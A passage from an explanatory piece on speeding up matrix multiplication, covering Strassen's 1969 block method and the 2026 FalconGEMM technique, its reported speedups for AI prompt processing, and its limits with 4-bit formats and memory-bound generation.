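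Simpler shortcuts already save a little. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two grids, each divided into four blocks, with seven block multiplications instead of eight. This reduces the multiplying by 12.5% but requires extra additions. The additions create intermediate results that the chip has to write to memory and read back, which can cancel the saving.

*FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reduces that traffic by merging steps so that more of the data stays on the chip. It also predicts whether a shortcut is worthwhile for a given grid and chip, and uses the ordinary method if it isn't. On two Nvidia GPUs and several ordinary processors, it was 8% to 18% faster than standard software. With three current AI models, it sped up prompt reading by 11% to 18% on average.

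That equals four to six months of progress at 38% a year, without buying a new chip. But the gain may be harder to get in the shortest number formats, because the sum of two 4-bit numbers often doesn't fit in 4 bits. And when a model generates answers for only a few users, the chip mostly waits for data from memory, so doing fewer multiplications would save almost nothing.
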